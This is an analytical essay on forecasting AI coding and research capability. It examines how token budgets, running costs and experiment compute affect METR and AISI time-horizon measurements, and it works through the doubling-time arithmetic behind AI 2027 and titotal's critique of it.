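Another cybersecurity result seems to support the finding that larger token budgets raise the level of measured time horizons. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when evaluators reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. But rerunning only the failures also gives the agent a second attempt, so the extra tokens account for only part of the rise. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 75% chance of solving it in two, even with the same budget per run.

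### How far to trust the 14-hour horizon

The 14-hour figure is longer than any task AISI used. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a few months earlier, reports that the longest task takes 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. Human experts had attempted those six only a few times. AISI kept the 2.5 million token cap for its trend partly because agents did so well without it that their horizons could not be calculated.

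The July estimate uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so can give a finite horizon even when an agent solves almost every task. The length of that horizon depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The direction of the change is much more certain than the exact figure.

The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier results. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the cap evidently wasn't stopping these models on the tasks where it should have limited them most. The models may have failed more often on some shorter tasks, or the calculation may have made the smaller budget look worse than it was. In July, AISI counted any success that came after the cap as a failure. An agent with 50 million tokens may explore more widely at first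 than one that knows it has 2.5 million, so cutting off its run can understate what it would have done with the smaller budget. METR warns that, for this reason, cutting off long runs can produce a different curve from running the agent separately with each budget.

Longer attacks provide better evidence that some tasks need large budgets. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

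Agents also have an advantage in cybersecurity because they can usually tell whether an attack has worked. They can often check their results in code and mathematics too. On HealthBench, where the agents had no tools and no way to test their advice, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

Newer models don't use extra tokens better on every kind of task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models by release date, largely on question-answering benchmarks. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped improving, but they didn't consistently gain more from each additional token. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. This relationship was weak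 on SWE-Bench Pro and absent or nearly so on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Forecasters therefore can't apply a 60% change in slope to every benchmark.

### METR's budgets

AI 2027 extends time horizons measured by METR, which checks that its agents had enough tokens. Kwa and colleagues set the original limits high enough for success rates to level off. In a February 2026 note for METR, Jurkovic tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a budget of 8 million tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The model's score had not clearly levelled off by the end of that budget. He then raised the budget to 32 million tokens, and in a preliminary measurement the time horizon barely changed.

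Some of the failures in that test came from poor judgement and had little to do with the token budget. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results.

AISI accepts that METR's results may mean large token budgets help less on some software tasks than in cybersecurity. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro also suggests this. Forecasters have good reason to add a large correction for token budget to AISI's horizons at 2.5 million tokens, but little reason to add one to METR's horizons for models up to about the level of Opus 4.5.

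But a token budget that is adequate for one model may be too small for its successors. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is about five times as long as Opus 4.5's. AISI's exponents imply that tasks of that length need three to five times as many tokens, so a limit of 8 million would have to rise to between 25 and 40 million to be equivalent. The limit would have to be about 90 to 250 million for tasks that take a human a month. Even that may be too low for some projects. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

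These budgets are based on the assumption that future models will need as many tokens for a given task as current ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks they compared, so the number needed may grow more slowly than these budgets. If evaluators don't raise their token limits at least as fast as the number needed grows, time horizons will appear to level off even while agents continue to improve.

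## Running costs and compute for experiments

A larger token budget lets an agent finish more tasks, but the extra tokens cost money. A superhuman coder has to be efficient enough for a company to run thousands of fast copies on 5% of its computing power, and an agent that succeeds with an unlimited budget may fall far short of that.

For a company with 200 engineers, the milestone means having 30 times as many agents as engineers, each working 30 times as fast, which amounts to the output of at least 180,000 people. If the agents cost as much per task as engineers paid $120 an hour, running them for one working year would cost $43 billion. The company would have to spend about $860 billion a year on computing for that to be 5% of its computing budget. If the agents cost one-thirtieth as much per task as people, $29 billion a year would be enough.

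An Automated Coder only has to replace the 200 engineers. If it costs as much as they do, running it takes $48 million a year, or 5% of a computing budget of just under $1 billion. Human cost parity, which requires that an AI cost no more than a person, is therefore strict enough for an Automated Coder but much too lenient for a superhuman coder.

### The cost-and-speed gap

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, an AI at the start of the cost-and-speed gap can already do the company's projects as cheaply and quickly as its engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimate how long developers would need to get from there to running 30 times as many AI agents as the company has engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as an engineer.

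| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, in months | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 80% interval, in months | 1 to 48 | 1 to 36 | 4.5 to 36 |
| Assumed yearly fall in cost | 10-fold to 10,000-fold | about 10-fold | 10-fold to 50-fold |

Lifland starts from Epoch AI's data on token prices, in which the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench, the cost fell about tenfold in four months, between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though later data suggested this drop was unusually large. Lifland concludes that a thirtyfold fall would take 0.35 to 1.5 years, and then widens the range.

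He assumes that the thirtyfold gain in speed would come with the thirtyfold fall in cost. This assumption is reasonable if agents get cheaper by using fewer tokens, because an agent that writes a thirtieth as much also finishes in about a thirtieth of the time. It doesn't hold if the price per token falls instead. In Epoch AI's data, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only a 3.5-fold gain in speed.

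Jurkovic estimates that costs fall tenfold per year, based partly on the prices of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Those prices imply a faster fall of more than 20-fold a year, since GPT-4's output tokens cost 100 times as much as GPT-4o mini's and the models came out about a year and a half apart. But he guesses that the first capable systems will need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper just to compete with an engineer. At his tenfold rate, that alone would take one to two years, so a median of six months looks short, though he allows that developers might keep running costs low from the start.

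FutureSearch estimated how long closing the gap would take in several cases. If only cost has to fall thirtyfold, and it falls 50-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 10.5 months. If cost and speed have to improve separately, they need a combined 900-fold improvement, which takes about three years at tenfold a year. FutureSearch's median is much closer to the first estimate.

In December 2025 the forecasters added a correction to Lifland's reasoning. It counts speed and the number of copies separately, and treats speed as the more valuable of the two, because agents working side by side sometimes have to wait for each other. An agent that is ten times as fast counts as 100 parallel agents, the square of its speed. A superhuman coder therefore needs

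30 × 30² = 27,000 times as much parallel labour

On the RE-Bench trend, agents become ten times as fast every four months, so parallel labour grows 100-fold every four months, or a millionfold a year, and a 27,000-fold increase takes about 0.7 years. On Epoch AI's trend, token prices fall thirtyfold and speed doubles every nine months. A model that runs twice as fast uses computing power twice as quickly, so the company can run 15 times as many copies, not 30. Multiplying 15 by 2² gives 60-fold growth every nine months, and the same 27,000-fold increase takes about 1.9 years.

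The midpoint of the two trends on a logarithmic scale is a little over 14 months with or without squaring the speed. Without squaring, ten times the speed would count as only ten parallel agents, and the trends would give about 1.0 and 1.5 years. The midpoint is about twice Lifland's published median and close to FutureSearch's. Lifland expected the real transition to look more like the RE-Bench trend, which would put his corrected figure closer to nine months.

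The time-horizon method uses a smaller allowance of four months. METR's agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, and about five times faster, so Lifland and Jurkovic cut the 6.9 months by roughly half. Halving is about right, because agents that start with a five- to tenfold advantage still need between a third and a half of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to reach a thirtyfold one. With the same starting advantage, the corrected calculation would give about 6 months on the RE-Bench trend and 14 or 15 on Epoch AI's. All of this assumes that agents will still be much cheaper than people when they can do month-long projects.

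### Whether spending is driving the trend

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this assumption may be wrong. He takes the cost of using a model on a task at its 50% time horizon and divides it by the hours a person would need. If running a model with a two-hour horizon on a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. A rising hourly cost would mean that agents are becoming less cost-competitive with people even as their horizons grow.

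Ord's figures come from a METR chart of how each model's horizon rises with spending. For people the line is roughly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Agents' horizons rise steeply at first and then level off, so the last gains are expensive. Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour at its most economical point and $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's figure for a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

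Across the models on the chart, those with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending accounts for part of METR's trend, and he expects practical use to fall further and further behind that trend. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that the point at which a curve "flattens" is partly arbitrary, and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5, the models with his most striking figures, from those of o1, an older and expensive model.

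The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research gives a different explanation for rising bills in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A longer task takes an agent more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. If a new model handles tasks twice as long at twice the cost per task, its cost as a share of human wages hasn't changed, and the next model can do the same. But a company that gets its gain by raising spending from 3% of human cost to 30% can't repeat that increase without the agent costing more than the person. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from longer tasks at a steady share of human cost, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

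Redwood's argument works well against anyone who looks only at the total cost, but less well against Ord, whose hourly cost already accounts for longer tasks. Redwood illustrates the argument with invented data, which can't show whether the share is rising.

A later reply to Ord used METR's data on individual runs, with costs estimated from token counts and list prices. For recent leading models, the median successful run on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what human wages would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Capping the agent's spending at 1/32 of human cost hardly slowed the growth in horizons, which doubled about every three months with or without the cap.

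The two analyses differ mainly because of how Ord calculates the cost. To reach its full horizon, a model needs a budget large enough for tasks well beyond that horizon, since some successes on very long tasks pull the fitted curve up. Ord divides this budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the budget it needed to reach a horizon in that range was over $10. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates the cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model.

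The reply has the better evidence on the trend because it measures what the runs cost. The 3% figure is less certain, since agents probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs raises the costs of several reasoning models, but there is still no upward trend. The tasks in the data are also much shorter than month-long projects.

### What an eight-hour task costs

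Suppose an engineer earns $120 an hour, so an eight-hour task costs $960. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours tries the same task at 3% of that cost, or $29 per attempt. It needs two attempts per success on average, so each success costs $58. If an engineer then spends half an hour checking whether each attempt worked, that adds $60 per attempt and raises the average cost of a success to $178.

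That calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 50% chance of success. In practice, an agent fails some tasks no matter how often it tries, so a company might let it try once and then give the tasks it failed to an engineer. The table compares this policy with repeated attempts at three running costs, two of them from Ord's analysis.

| Agent's running cost | One attempt | Agent retries until it succeeds | Engineer takes over after one failure |
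|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of human cost | $29 | $178 | $569 |
| $120 an hour (GPT-5, two-hour tasks) | $960 | $2,040 | $1,500 |
| $350 an hour (o3, full horizon) | $2,800 | $5,720 | $3,340 |

At Ord's prices, a company would spend less by giving the whole task to the engineer. If the agent costs 3% as much as the engineer, it saves money under either policy, and most of the remaining cost is human time. Even if the agent were free, the average cost would fall only from $178 to $120 with retries, or from $569 to $540 without them. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones because a struggling agent keeps going, but even if they cost three times as much, the average with retries would be $235.

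A superhuman coder could not depend on this much human checking. With 6,000 fast agents and 200 engineers, the company would have 30 agents per engineer, with each agent producing a month's work in under six hours. Reliability and good self-checking would therefore save more than cheaper tokens would.

Token costs could still matter on long projects. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) lists the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest budgets of roughly 90 to 250 million tokens for tasks that take a person a month. If nearly all of those are input tokens, an attempt would cost $720 to $2,000, or about 4% to 10% of a month's wages at $120 an hour. Output tokens would raise the cost, and discounts for text the model has already read would lower it.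 An agent at that price easily meets human cost parity but could cost up to three times as much as the thirtyfold target allows.

### Hardware for experiments

The price of tokens covers only the agent's reading and writing. AI research also needs hardware to train and test models, and experiments can't always run 30 times as fast just because the agent works that fast. If a training run takes two days, even a fast agent has to wait for the result or work on something else.

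Benchmarks avoid most of this problem by using small experiments and giving every agent a fixed amount of hardware, such as the single graphics processor in PostTrainBench. Researchers at a leading company share a much larger pool of hardware but must compete for it. Testing a change to how a large model is trained can cost millions of dollars in computing.

Experiments can become expensive even at small scale, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under two minutes. In a 2026 test, evaluators gave each of six models up to $10,000 and 32 graphics processors to improve on a record from March. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The evaluators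 estimated that people achieve a 1% speed-up for roughly $2,500 of labour.

The agents used hardware much less sparingly than people do. Two of the contest's most prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. They mostly tested ideas on a single processor and saved the full machine for the end. The agents always had access to all 32 processors, so they had little reason to economise. The evaluators thought a better setup would have cut the cost considerably, but it probably would not have led to much larger speed-ups, because much of the agents' effort went into adjusting settings.

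Agents can do well on a benchmark by running many cheap experiments. On RE-Bench, agents called the scoring function at least 25 times an hour. If every call required a $100 training run, that rate would cost at least $2,500 an hour, about 20 times an engineer's wage. When experiments are expensive, an agent has to decide which few are worth running, and a benchmark with cheap experiments hardly tests that skill.

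### How much extra labour is worth

Scarce hardware also limits how much a company gains from more researchers, human or artificial. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same hardware, a company could design its experiments more carefully, but it couldn't run a thousand times as many of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this limit. They combine research compute K and research labour L in a standard economic formula:

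research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. When σ is zero, extra labour without extra compute adds nothing.

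Companies' past choices give some evidence about σ. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will shift strongly towards computing. Whitfill and Wu looked for such shifts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, so that each experiment gets more expensive as models grow. This lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

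These results conflict, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result.

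A company may also be able to learn about large models from small experiments. If its researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but if AI researchers improved it, extra labour would relieve the shortage of compute.

To allow for the limit, Lifland and Jurkovic suggest a rule of thumb that a 50% increase in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments would hold the researchers back. The formula gives about the same result if labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1. The table keeps that weight and today's compute fixed and varies σ.

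| | Labour × 1.5 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 157 |
| σ = 1 | 1.14 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top three rows are almost identical with 50% more labour but differ by a factor of about 100 with 900 times as much. A company that measured a modest gain from AI today would therefore learn little about what a superhuman coder could add. Lifland's median estimate is that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. Both are near the row for σ = 1, particularly since a superhuman coder supplies only the coding part of research labour. If σ were 0.5, the speed-up could never exceed 1.5 times.

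The forecast also limits how much AI researchers can speed up overall progress. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithmic half, so when algorithmic progress is 8.5 times as fast, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast. They also assume that computing power will grow half as quickly from 2029, as companies find it harder to increase their spending.

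A coding error made the original simulation exaggerate the speed-up between its start and end values. In one example, where the speed-up starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the simulation gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The forecasters estimate that the error affected the median date by about nine months. In May 2025 Lifland had already replaced the simple multiplier with a model that combines labour and compute into research effort and accounts better for diminishing returns. That change delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 months in benchmarks and gaps, more than any of his other revisions that month.

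Economists still treat experiment compute as an open question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes it as a separate input and notes that it could become a bottleneck if better models can't replace it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs the automated researchers and leaves experiments to later work, so a forecast based on that paper alone would miss this possible bottleneck.

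The most direct evidence comes from METR's examination of research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and progress was already about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The lack of an observed bottleneck is evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute today. But a company that keeps buying hardware as its AI workforce grows might not notice a bottleneck until the workforce grows much faster than the hardware, as it would with a superhuman coder.

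## How far the forecast dates move

Evaluators usually express a correction to a time horizon as a multiple. For example, AISI's larger token budget made the best models' horizon seven times as long, and Lifland's allowance for realistic work makes the required horizon 20 times as long. If horizons double at a constant rate, a formula converts these multiples into months.

### Converting a factor into months

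If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, it reaches a required horizon H₁ after

t = T × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Making the required horizon f times as long has the same effect as making the current one f times as short. Both add log₂ f doublings, so

delay = T × log₂ f

A correction in the opposite direction brings the date forward by the same amount.

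The table applies the formula to four factors, using doubling times of 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and 4.5 months, the median in AI 2027. The factor of 5 is hypothetical, and the other three are published or follow from published figures. The results in months are new calculations.

| Factor | Example | Shift if T is 3.6 months | Shift if T is 4.5 months |
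|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | All of METR's human times are too long or too short | 4 months either way | 5 months either way |
| 5 | Reviewers reject three in eight solutions that pass the tests | 8 months later | 10 months later |
| 7 | AISI raises its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million | 10 months earlier | 13 months earlier |
| 20 | Lifland allows for the difference between METR's tasks and real work | 16 months later | 19 months later |

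If horizons double at a constant rate, an error in the horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount whether the milestone is one year away or ten. The shift is smaller when horizons double faster. A tenfold error moves the date by nearly two years if they double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to early 2025, but by one year if they double every 3.6 months.

Random error in a single measurement can move a forecast date as much as a change of setting can. Cotra's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. Starting from the bottom of that interval rather than the top would make the forecast date 13 to 16 months later.

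Some timing errors don't change the forecast date because they affect the current horizon and the required horizon equally. Lifland set his required horizon at ten years for tasks timed the way METR times them. If METR's contractors take 2.3 times as long as they should on every task, both horizons are too long by that factor, and the date stays the same. The error does change the date when the forecaster measures the required horizon on a different scale, such as the working time of a company's best engineers.

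### When each doubling is faster than the last

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, before counting any help from AI in the research. He gave another 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more.

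In the superexponential case, the time needed for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so a horizon that starts doubling in early 2025 passes every finite length by about the end of 2028.

The next table gives the months needed to reach each of four required horizons from the forecast's starting point of 15 minutes. It leaves out AI's contribution to research speed and the extra months for cost.

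| Required horizon, in working time | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic's month and a half) | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 1,000 hours (Lifland's six months of real work) | 32 | 54 | 96 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland's ten years on METR's tasks) | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 2.4 million hours (the top of Lifland's range) | 41 | 104 | 365 |

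Raising the requirement from 1,000 to 20,000 hours delays the forecast date by about 5 months in the first column, 19 in the second and 72 in the third. Changing the allowance for realistic work from 5 to 20 could move the date less than the choice of curve does. For a ten-year requirement, the choice of curve moves the date by three years between the first two columns alone.

The forecast also depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, the horizon would reach ten years after 37 months. It would take 51 months if the reduction were 5%, and 28 months if it were 15%.

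The benchmarks-and-gaps method depends much less on the shape of the curve because it extrapolates over a shorter distance. The horizon must grow from two and a half hours at RE-Bench saturation to about 90 hours, the middle of the forecasters' range for their first milestone, which takes roughly five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, the whole increase takes 15 or 16 months at a constant pace and 13 if each doubling is 10% faster than the one before.

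### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of these models, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon or the requirement, so the measured horizon has little influence on the date. Titotal credited a Reddit user with showing this in the forecasters' own simulation. When the user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

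The formula leads to the same conclusion. Starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. If the required horizon is ten years, those doublings would take more than 13 years at a constant pace but add only eight months on the superexponential curve.

Titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 15 minutes and the 10% as exact and had given little reason for choosing 10%. The forecasters had argued on conceptual grounds that later doublings are easier. On the 10% curve, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 63% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that this holds for people, and doubted it more for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

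Titotal also objected to how the simulation modelled AI's contribution to research. It sped up progress as AI improved, so even its "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially. Titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The high figure appears to come from the coding error that the forecasters disclosed in December 2025. The formula they meant to use can't produce a multiplier below 1, however far back someone runs it, so it would have done much better on titotal's test.

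### The reply and the changes

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. In their longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they argued that the problems did not make the model bad and that a forecaster has to make a best guess about every factor that matters. They also asked what better model titotal would recommend.

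Lifland responds to the nanosecond test by arguing that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon. The case for such growth is stronger at long horizons, where an AI may already have most of the planning skills needed for even longer tasks. Someone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should therefore also lower their estimate of that chance.

This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it makes corrections to the starting horizon more important. Suppose today's horizon on real work is 20 times shorter than METR's figure, and growth begins to accelerate only once the real-work horizon reaches 15 minutes. The real-work horizon must then double 4.3 times, at the full four and a half months each, before growth accelerates, so the correction makes the forecast date 19 months later instead of 5. The forecast is insensitive to the correction only if growth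 has already begun to accelerate on real work as well as on METR's tasks.

Lifland had changed the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. In the new version, growth is superexponential from the start in 25% of runs, and the chance that superexponential growth has begun increases with the time horizon. The new version also treats the rate at which doubling times shorten as uncertain. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix, the new schedule moved the forecast five months later in the time-horizon method and one month earlier in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which starts from longer horizons. The uncertain rate added another month in each.

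Titotal was not satisfied, because about 90% of runs now became superexponential eventually. In most runs that change came in the future, so the recent acceleration in METR's data couldn't justify it, and only the conceptual argument was left to support it.

Titotal was right that the curve had too much influence for an assumption with so little support. The forecasters have since come close to agreeing about its influence. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about superexponential growth, which could produce "vastly different predictions", as a major weakness of the time-horizon approach. They added that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. One user of their December 2025 model reported that switching to purely exponential growth, relative to computing power and better algorithms, moved the forecast for the Automated Coder to 2042.

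The idea of an infinite horizon is disputed. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length could still have a finite horizon, because METR scores agents on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, and success rates can keep falling on longer tasks even for a superhuman system. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a commenter argued that the horizon of even a vastly superhuman AI would go from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 but always remain finite. That argument rules out an infinite horizon but not a long period of accelerating growth.

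### What the data show about the curve

The 20 months after early 2025 provide a partial test of whether the doubling time is shrinking. With a constant doubling time of four and a half months, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes would have grown to a little over five hours. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, it would have reached about 12 hours. METR's November measurements imply 4.5 to 7 hours, which fits a constant doubling time better.

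METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, however, supports faster growth than the forecasters' median. It matches the superexponential curve's average doubling time over those 20 months. But it doesn't show that growth is accelerating, because a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would also have produced a 12-hour horizon. The horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours may also be low because METR's new tasks are harder for their length.

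Over the next 12 months, the superexponential curve would multiply the horizon by more than 70, while a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply it by 10. Evaluators may still have trouble telling the curves apart, because on either one the horizon would soon exceed the longest tasks they have for testing AIs.

Other analysts have also found that the past data fit very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two curves that matched METR's early results almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to results from the revised task set. All four predicted the known results about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. A METR researcher replied to Moss that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the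 curves would fit those early years badly. The researcher guessed that steady exponential growth or a slight acceleration would fit the whole period best.

The curve may also depend on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author thinks growth is already well into its superexponential phase for software tasks that are easy to check. On those tasks an agent can write tests, find its mistakes and keep improving the result, so poor judgement does less damage. On other tasks it may not notice that it has gone wrong.

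If so, fitting an accelerating curve to tasks with a scorer and then adding a fixed number of months for real work would give a date that is too early.

### Changes of slope

A change in the doubling time affects the date differently from a change in the horizon, because its effect builds up with every doubling. If the doubling time changes from T₁ to T₂ with n doublings still to go, the date moves by

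shift = n × (T₂ − T₁)

AISI's larger token budget changed the level and also cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. The table shows how much each change moves the forecast date for milestones at different distances. It counts the change in level first, using the old doubling time.

| Doublings to go with the smaller budget | Months with the smaller budget | Months with the larger budget | Gain from the longer horizon | Gain from the steeper trend |
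|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| 9 | 42 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 12 | 56 | 27 | 13 | 16 |

The longer horizon accounts for about two-thirds of the gain for the nearest milestone, but the steeper trend matters more for the most distant one. The trend's contribution is also less certain, because it assumes that the benefit of the larger budget will keep growing with future models. METR's results suggest a much smaller budget effect on its own software tasks, so 29 months would be too large a correction to a forecast based on METR's data.

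According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four in April 2026. He also reduced the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A calculation that assumes constant growth shows which change mattered more. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

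| | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years required | 62 months | 45 months |
| One year required | 53 months | 39 months |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 15 to 17 months, and the lower requirement by 6 to 9. Together they bring it forward by 23 months. Measuring each change separately from the old forecast and adding the results gives 26, which is too high because a lower requirement saves less time when growth is faster. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about a year and a half, which makes sense if his model already included quick later doublings.

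Comparing the whole scenario with actual events also shows later dates moving further. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events the scenario places at the start of 2027 would come about 11 months late, and those at the end of 2027 about 18 months late. At the 75% they had estimated in July, the delays would be 7 and 11 months. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to progress, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to add to the delay.

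### Re-analyses of METR's data

Several statisticians and independent analysts have checked how much METR's results depend on the way it calculates them. The doubling time has changed less in these checks than the time horizons have.

METR treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty from the small number of people who timed each task, failed attempts and times that METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the margins of error on the horizons widened by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as times usually differ between people, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

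If a milestone is 12 doublings away and each doubling takes 3.6 months, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the forecast date by about four months. The factor of 2.3 moves it by four or five months, so for a distant milestone the doubling time, which seems more robust, can contribute as much error as that factor.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might have a larger effect on the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, who would finish them faster than an ordinary professional. If so, METR would be underestimating the horizons of the newest models, which are the ones that solve such tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than it reports.

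METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that errors in task lengths probably make the best models' 50% horizons too long. Correcting the errors might shorten these horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. By the formula, a 30% reduction would make the forecast date about two months later, and a 60% reduction would make it five or six months later. The same correction might lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, which would make the date about a month earlier.

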